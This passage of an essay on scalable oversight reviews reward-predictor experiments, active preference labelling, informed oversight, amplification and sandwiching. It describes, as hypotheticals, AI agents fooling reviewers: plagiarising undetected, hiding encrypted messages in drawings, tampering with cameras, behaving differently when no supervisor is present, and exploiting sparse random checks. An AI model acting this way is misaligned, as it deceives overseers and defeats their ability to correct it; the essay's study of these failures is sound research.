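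The 2017 experiments didn't measure how well an agent notices a change of context or acts sensibly under uncertainty, the two abilities Christiano had hoped to study. The task never changed midway. The agent's reward was the average of the three predictions, so a move that the predictors valued at 0, 5 and 10 was as attractive as one they all valued at 5. The program used disagreement among the predictors to choose questions, but not to choose actions.

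### A gap in the gridworlds

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published later in 2017, could have provided those tests. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the preferences paper. The gridworlds paper offers eight kinds of safety problem as small grids in which an agent moves from cell to cell, but scalable oversight isn't among them. The paper explains that scalable oversight was one of several topics, along with reward learning and interpretability, that proved "more difficult to specify" as gridworlds, and that the researchers didn't consider it unimportant. According to the same paper, OpenAI's Gym did have a few tasks for scalable oversight, but only with the cart-pole.

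This seems odd, because hiding a reward takes a few lines of code, and the gridworlds already have most of what's needed. Each one gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score, the performance function, that measures what the designers really want. Showing the agent that score on 1% of episodes would turn any of them into a semi-supervised problem.

The likely obstacle is that the grids are too simple for a scarcity of reward labels to matter. None is larger than ten cells by ten, so an agent could learn most of the reward function from one or two labels per cell. A convincing test needs a reward that takes a lot of effort to judge, which is hard to build into a grid this small.

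One of the eight problems, "absent supervisor", resembles semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which the agent can predict which episodes will be labelled. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether this is one of them. Stepping on a certain yellow tile brings a punishment only if the supervisor is there, but the designers want the agent to behave the same way in both cases. This is harder than semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the agent knows that an unlabelled episode has a reward it can't see, so it can assume that the punishment still applies. In the gridworld, when the supervisor is absent, the agent sees a reward with no punishment in it, which is good evidence that the tile is harmless. DeepMind's two standard agents had no mechanism for getting round this. They learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly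 on the hidden score in this kind of problem, as the researchers had expected.

### Learning from records

By 2020 some researchers, including Konyushkova and colleagues, were again using the term "semi-supervised" for agents that learn from logged data. Their success with imperfect reward predictors tests only part of the 2016 proposal. The 2016 problem differs from ordinary semi-supervised learning because the unlabelled data change with the policy, and logged data stay fixed. Training on a fixed log also leaves no way to request another label when the new policy does something strange, which the Pong agents with early labels had needed.

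### A tenfold saving with language models

For language models, the scarce label is usually a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how many of these choices a model needs. They report matching the results of 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000, and extrapolate that this tenfold saving would grow to a thousandfold with more data.

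The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of small language models. It had learned from examples of good responses but had not yet been through RLHF. They had 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects from coding to creative writing, and 1,000 more for the final evaluation. The evaluation measured the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's.

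Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of spending the choices:

- Offline training collects every choice on responses from the original model, fits a reward model to them, and only then trains the language model. This is the baseline.
- Periodic training stops after every 25,600 choices, retrains both models from scratch on everything collected so far, and uses the new language model to write the next responses.
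- Online training updates both models a little after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed exploration is online training that also selects which responses to ask about.

For the last of these, the program generates 16 responses to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which of two responses the judge would choose, and the program sends the judge the pair on which their predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers.

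This is the same idea as the three predictors of 2017, and here it clearly helped. The conditions were better because the program had a hundred estimates instead of three, and it compared responses that the current model might give to a real prompt, so its questions were less likely to be about situations that don't matter.

The online methods also suffered from what the researchers call tanking, in which a model improves for a while and then collapses. The training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus one half, so a response with a 60% chance of winning gets +0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. Adding a small positive constant to both signals prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance.

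This setup resembles semi-supervised reinforcement learning in the 2016 sense, with each response as an episode one action long and the judge's preferences in place of the true reward. In every round, the program gets the judge's choices on 64 prompts, then trains on another 64 that have no label at that point, only the reward model's estimates. It trains on up to four responses per prompt, or 512 in a round, and the judge has compared 128 of them. The label rate is therefore at least 25%, far above the 0.55% of the Atari experiments. The saving came from learning more from each choice, and the experiment doesn't test how much the language model can improve using estimates alone.

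It also leaves out the central decision in active labelling, which is choosing the prompts to ask about. The program selects one pair of responses to ask about for every prompt in its first batch, including the easy ones where all 16 responses are much the same. Asghari and colleagues list the choice of prompts as future work, and it might save a good deal more labelling.

### What the tenfold figure measures

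The judge in these experiments was a program that used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. This is a sensible way to run 200,000 comparisons many times over. The researchers picked a model much larger than the one being trained so that its preferences would be too complex for the smaller one to copy easily. But the same program supplied the choices and measured the win rate, so the result shows that the language model learned the program's preferences from fewer choices. The experiments didn't test whether people would prefer its responses.

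The simulated judge also makes the learner's task easier because it turns its scores into choices with the same formula that the reward model assumes, which is the one the 2017 paper used for comparisons of clips. Real people get tired, disagree with one another and change their standards. When Christiano and colleagues compared the two directly in Atari in 2017, a set of human comparisons often worked about as well as a set of simulated ones 40% smaller. If people's inconsistency slowed all four methods equally, the tenfold ratio would stay the same. It would shrink if people were least consistent on the pairs that are most informative to the program, which seems quite possible.

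The choice of baseline makes the new method's advantage look somewhat larger. Offline training uses labels only on the original model's responses, and the Pong volleys had already shown in 2017 what can go wrong when all the labels are collected early. Even without clever selection of questions, periodic and online training both did much better than offline training, so some of the tenfold saving comes from collecting labels throughout training. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active selection for language models reported two- to fivefold savings, on narrower sets of prompts.

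Other groups will find the result hard to check because the prompts come from an internal collection and the paper states that it doesn't give enough detail to reproduce the work. The tenfold figure is credible for this model and this judge, but it is too early to assume it holds for others.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To project the saving, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

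$$w(n)=1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants that differ between methods. Every doubling of n cuts the share of lost comparisons by the same factor, and the share falls faster when b is larger. The researchers expect a million choices with the new method to match a billion with offline training, based on where the two curves reach the same height.

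The algebra shows how much depends on the fit. Let k be the new method's b divided by the offline method's. Setting the two win rates equal, the number of offline choices that match n choices with the new method is proportional to $n^k$, so the saving is proportional to $n^{k-1}$. If the saving is 10 at 20,000 choices, then at a million, which is 50 times as many, it is

$$10\times50^{\,k-1}$$

A thousandfold saving requires k to be about 2.18. If k were 2, the saving would be 500-fold, and if it were 1.5, about 70-fold. An 8% error in k, which is the ratio of two fitted exponents, is therefore enough to halve the headline figure.

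The range of the data makes such an error likely. With 200,000 training prompts and one choice for each, a million choices is at least five times more than the experiments could have used, and a billion is 5,000 times more than the offline method had. The curve also assumes that both methods would approach a win rate of 100% with enough choices, but a nine-billion-parameter model may well stop improving before then. The saving would be smaller than projected if the new method levelled off first. If the offline method levelled off first, no number of offline choices would let it catch up, and the saving would have no limit. That isn't absurd, since Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found current RLHF gained little from much more preference data.

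The direction of the trend is more believable than its size. A method that keeps collecting choices about its own latest responses should have a growing advantage over one that collects them only about the original model's responses, because the original model's responses become less relevant as training goes on. But nobody has run the experiment with a million choices, from people or from a program, so the thousandfold saving is still a forecast.

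## What if no reliable evaluation exists at any price?

The 2016 proposal assumes that somebody can judge the agent's work correctly, given enough time. If a user could spend a month in the office and still miss a hidden mess, the agent would have no true reward to learn from.

More labels wouldn't solve that. Suppose reviewers rate one kind of work 0.2 too high on average, and single ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. With n reviews, the typical error of the average rating is

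$$\sqrt{0.2^2+\frac{0.5^2}{n}}$$

This is 0.22 for 25 reviews and 0.20 for 2,500. A learner that learns more from each label can shrink only the part that depends on n.

The ratings don't have to be perfect. If a reviewer marks everything down by the same amount, the agent still learns to do the right thing. But of everything the agent might try, including tricks that no reviewer has seen before, the highest-rated behaviour has to be one that people want.

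Christiano acknowledged in his May 2016 essay that designing such a ground truth is a serious challenge, but he expected an expensive objective to be easier to design than a cheap one. A larger budget can only add options, since anyone who can pay for a three-hour review can also choose a glance at the floor. He noted elsewhere that evaluating one particular action is strictly easier than producing a fast program that evaluates any action. For example, a person can tell that a particular phone belongs to somebody without being able to write a general rule for lost property. This is a good reason to prefer expensive evaluations, but the best available evaluation might still be poor.

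### Defining an evaluation and paying for it

Christiano treated the design of the evaluation as a separate problem, which he called reward engineering, a term from Daniel Dewey. An agent A acts for one episode, and an evaluator turns a transcript of what A saw and did into a reward between 0 and 1. A's builders can call on a second agent, H, as often as they like to help with the evaluation. H is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The builders have to design the evaluation so that A can maximise its reward only by making good decisions too.

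The result might be far too expensive to use alone, so a working system would combine it with semi-supervised reinforcement learning, to make it practical, and with methods for avoiding failures too harmful to happen even once. Christiano's January 2017 slides still list semi-supervised learning and getting an expert to train a weaker agent as separate items. Solving the problem of scarce labels completely would not make reward engineering any easier.

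Christiano knew of three basic ways to use H. In direct supervision, H rates what A does. In imitation learning, A learns to produce transcripts that look like H's. In inverse reinforcement learning, the builders infer which reward H seems to be pursuing and train A on it.

Imitation goes wrong when A is clumsier than H. In Christiano's example, H stacks blocks quickly and the tower stays up 99% of the time, but A's tower always falls at that speed. A should work slowly, which H never does. An A that imitates H is more likely to stack quickly and knock the tower over, because H does that 1% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning also has trouble here. If H always builds a perfect tower, its behaviour doesn't show whether a tall, shaky tower is better than a short, stable one, and A may have to choose between them. An inferred reward can also act as a supervisor by scoring A's transcripts,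 and A can then fool it in the same ways it could fool H.

Even an honest, careful person may not have a single answer. Christiano pointed out that people have imperfect access to their own preferences, and that different ways of asking can produce inconsistent or biased answers. If a user rates an evening's cleaning 0.8 when asked about the room and 0.4 when asked about her desk, it isn't obvious which number the robot should learn from.

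### A smarter reviewer who knows less

Direct supervision works if the reviewer is better informed than the agent about what is good. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this more exactly. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y, and B(y) the reward that the overseer gives it. The reward should be an efficient estimate of the value relative to the agent, which means that the agent knows nothing that would let it predict whether the overseer's rating is too high or too low. Then for every action,

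$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)]=\mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average given everything the agent knows. The action with the highest expected rating is then also the best one. It would be natural to expect any overseer who is smarter than the agent to meet this condition, but often she doesn't.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two floor polishes, X and Y, and one of them will stain the wood in ten years. X gives a slightly better shine. The robot also has an oracle, a device that always answers truthfully, which tells it which polish stains. The reviewer is much cleverer than the robot, but she has no oracle and can find no sign of the damage, so she thinks each polish is equally likely to be the one that stains.

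| The oracle's answer | True value of X | True value of Y | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X stains | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Y stains | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The reviewer's ratings are the best possible given what she knows. But a robot trained on them always uses X and gets an average true value of 0.6, while a robot that acted on the oracle would average 0.95. More reviews or longer ones wouldn't help, because the reviewer would still be missing a fact.

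The robot could tell the reviewer what the oracle told it. If she believes the robot and it is honest, it uses Y when X stains and gets 0.9, which is better than 0.6. But it could get 1.0 by claiming every time that Y stains and using X. Once the reviewer suspects this, the robot's reports are no use to her unless she can check them.

In the polish example, a robot that keeps quiet merely wastes its knowledge. An agent can also earn reward by using its knowledge against the reviewer. Taylor and colleagues' novel-writing program did this by plagiarising, and Christiano gives the same problem in terms of pictures. Suppose a program that should draw something original can copy any of a million existing pictures. An original drawing earns 0.7. A copy earns 0.95 if the reviewer doesn't recognise it and 0 if she does. If she has time to compare it with 10,000 pictures, she catches 1% of copies,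 and copying earns

$$0.99\times0.95\approx0.94$$

She would have to compare each drawing with about 263,000 pictures before originality paid better. The program had to look at only one.

This reviewer could still reach a correct verdict by comparing each drawing with all million pictures. Plagiarism can therefore be evaluated reliably, but only with a great deal of work, and semi-supervised learning could help with that. The program that hid encrypted messages in its drawings of cats is a harder case, since no realistic amount of checking would reveal them. Discussions of informed oversight tend to use both kinds of example, although a more thorough review could solve the first.

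Christiano later gave an example that may seem more important than original art, in which an agent defends a computer system from attackers. The agent's overseer can observe every bit that crosses the network and still not know which harmless-looking sequence will cause a great deal of trouble.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem in a system that makes plans. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The model may use information about the tampering to make its predictions, but a person looking at them sees only the happy people.

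### Getting at what the agent knows

If the reviewer could see how the agent arrived at its action, she would have the same information as the agent. Sometimes this is simple to arrange. If a drawing program has a mechanism for looking at particular pictures while it draws, its builders can show the reviewer which ones it used. But the program may have memorised a picture during training, in which case the copy is stored somewhere among millions of numerical weights. *Informed oversight* points out that this remedy requires the reviewer to understand something about the agent's internal structure, and that a remedy that worked for almost any agent would be better.

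Inspection can also miss faults that come from the training process. An agent that plots against its reviewer might reveal the plot in its reasoning, but training reinforces whatever gets a high reward, so it could produce an agent whose reasoning never mentions the reviewer and happens to lead to actions she overrates. One reply is that training changes an agent gradually, so the reviewer could inspect successive versions and go back to the point where a fault began. That might work if training is gradual and someone can see each early version of the fault.

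Another remedy is to reward the agent for explaining itself. Christiano suggested training an agent to choose an action and an explanation together, to maximise the reviewer's rating plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this breaks down when a good explanation lowers the rating. To illustrate with the drawing program, suppose the builders choose a weight w for the bonus. Confessing to a copy earns a bonus of 0.5w, and explaining an original drawing earns 0.1w because there is less to reveal.

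| What the program does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Copies and says nothing | 0.94 |
| Copies and confesses | 0.5w |
| Draws something original and explains it | 0.7 + 0.1w |

With these numbers, no weight makes the original drawing the best choice. It beats silent copying only if w is above 2.4, and at those weights the program does better still by copying and confessing. The builders could avoid this problem by rewarding the explanation separately from the action, but then they need a way to train one program on two conflicting objectives.

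A reviewer can instead make up for rare detection with a heavy penalty. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* assumes that the reviewer can describe a set of hints, at least one of which would expose the agent. For plagiarism, the hints are the million pictures. She picks one at random and compares it with the drawing. She has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing a copy, so the penalty has to be about 250,000 to cancel the 0.25 that the agent gains by copying. Comparing 10,000 pictures each time brings the penalty down to about 24.

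In principle, this works no matter how little the reviewer can check. But the hints have to include the picture that was copied, and someone has to estimate the probability of detection. Saunders also assumes that the agent correctly models the modified rewards. With one comparison per drawing, a program that learns only by trial and error would copy a million pictures, on average, before it received a penalty. The large corrections in Christiano's scheme for easily obtained rewards had the same weakness.

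*Informed oversight* mentions a more specialised solution for hidden messages, which is to reward the agent for choosing its action in a provably random way. A cat-drawing program could then show that the bits it should have picked at random contain no hidden message. This solution doesn't seem to carry over to other kinds of problem. Taylor and colleagues asked instead how to train agents to take actions that an intelligent overseer can assess.

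Christiano argues that if the reviewer tried to avoid these problems by giving low ratings to anything she doesn't understand, she would permanently rule out a large class of useful actions. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can either build it and see what happens or go without it. Helpers might eventually allow them to understand the design, but by then the AI may be proposing harder ones. Understanding an action is also a matter of degree, because almost everything an agent does has some consequences that the reviewer foresees and others that she doesn't.

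A person who makes her own decisions also has the second of these problems. She is worse off as a reviewer because something is searching for actions she will rate highly, and that search tends to find actions she overrates.

### From scarce reviews to work that people can't judge

By 2018 Christiano and others had made this harder problem central to their proposals. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out that human judgement fails as a training signal when a task is too complicated to evaluate directly. Their method, iterated amplification, continues the approach of ALBA and builds up a training signal for a difficult problem by combining solutions to easier ones.

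*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes a version based on reward predictors. People train an agent on work they can judge, then use it to help them judge a second agent's work, use the second to help with a third, and so on. In one example, an agent writes fantasy novels, and assistants help people judge them by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracking how the characters develop. People might also need such help to judge x86 machine code, which is too technical for most reviewers, or the addition of a new gene to an ecosystem, where the effects may take years to appear.

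The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. A reader can recognise a good novel without being able to write one. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where saying "yes" takes no effort but checking that answer may take as much work as answering the question. The paper proposes asking for an explanation as well, on the grounds that an explanation is usually easier to check than to find.

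People also have to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. If none of the assistants checks whether the plot comes from another book, the novelist can plagiarise without being caught. One agent could propose a division and another could look for gaps, but the second agent may have the same blind spots. The paper leaves open whether the early agents' mistakes would grow as they move up the chain or whether later training could reduce them.

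Since then, "scalable oversight" has mostly referred to this kind of problem. Bowman and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the term, but they want supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. To study this with the models of 2022, they used sandwiching, an experiment Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and at the end of each cycle the experts assess how well they did.

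In the 2016 proposal's terms, sandwiching has a label rate of zero while the participants are working. The experts only evaluate the result, so training an agent on a few of their labels would break the rules.

In Bowman and colleagues' simplified experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes, and an answer key took the place of the experts. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The assisted participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. Only five people worked on each set of 100 questions, and the researchers excluded one from each group who had scored far higher than the rest without help, at 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. The exclusions make sense, since the experiment is about people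 who can't already beat the model. But they also show that the gap between people who need the model and people who don't can be narrow.

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explains the change of emphasis with a graph. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to help a great deal until the two lines cross, and then to start failing. He thought the real problem lay beyond that point.

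Leike also proposed a way to measure progress without a correct answer to compare with. Researchers introduce a subtle flaw into a real response from a model, then show evaluators either the original or the flawed version and measure how often they find the flaw, with and without help from an AI assistant. In earlier work on summaries, people found more flaws when they had critiques written by a model. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent. The test also covers only flaws that somebody knew how to introduce, so success wouldn't show that evaluators can find flaws nobody has thought of.

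Some later definitions exclude the 2016 problem. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the goal as ensuring that AI systems behave as desired without relying on model solutions from humans. It includes training a large language model on imperfect labels from a smaller one, which is close to the meaning Engels gave the term in 2025. An agent that learns from a few correct reviews doesn't fit this description, because it relies completely on those reviews.

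### Is scarce judgement still a problem of its own?

The 2016 problem was arguably an easy special case that engineers have since dealt with. If people can judge the work, a reward predictor can extend their judgments to everything they didn't see, as it did in the Atari experiments of 2017. Training on such predictors is now routine. Leike's graph fits this view, since existing methods cover the tasks that people can evaluate.

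But the Atari result depended on quick judgements, and nobody has shown the same thing for three-hour reviews. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists the amount of feedback first among its five challenges, separately from how to judge work that is too complex for people. It discusses whether a reward predictor can become accurate enough on a realistic budget, and it gives one reason for optimism. An agent that is effective at many kinds of real tasks may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, so people would only have to point to them. But an agent that doesn't share human assumptions may extend the same few labels in ways that no person would. Christiano's guess that a sophisticated learner would need very few labels depends on which of these is true.

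The two problems are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Bowman and colleagues made the story questions in their experiment difficult by allowing only five minutes of reading, when any college-educated adult could answer them after 15 to 30. The fantasy novel is difficult to evaluate largely because somebody would have to read all of it. In both cases, as with the office robot, a reliable judgement is possible but takes too long.

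Scarcity returns inside the proposed solutions as well. Suppose that each evaluation uses 20 pieces of help from an assistant, that people check a fraction ε of them, and that checking one takes another evaluation with another 20 pieces of help. Over three levels, the number of evaluations behind each verdict at the top is

$$1+20\varepsilon+(20\varepsilon)^2$$

| Share of the help that people check | Evaluations for each verdict |
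|---|---|
| All of it | 421 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 1.24 |

Checking everything is impractical for most purposes, and Leike mentions in passing that people would evaluate the assistant only with some probability. He also worries that an assistant might recognise when a task is too hard for its current evaluators to check, and then act without constraint. Random checks can't prevent that, because they would fail even when they happened. When people are able to check the help they get, checking 1% of it is practical, but each piece of bad advice then has a 99% chance of going unexamined. The assistants would have to learn good behaviour from a small random sample of correct verdicts, which is semi-supervised reinforcement learning again.
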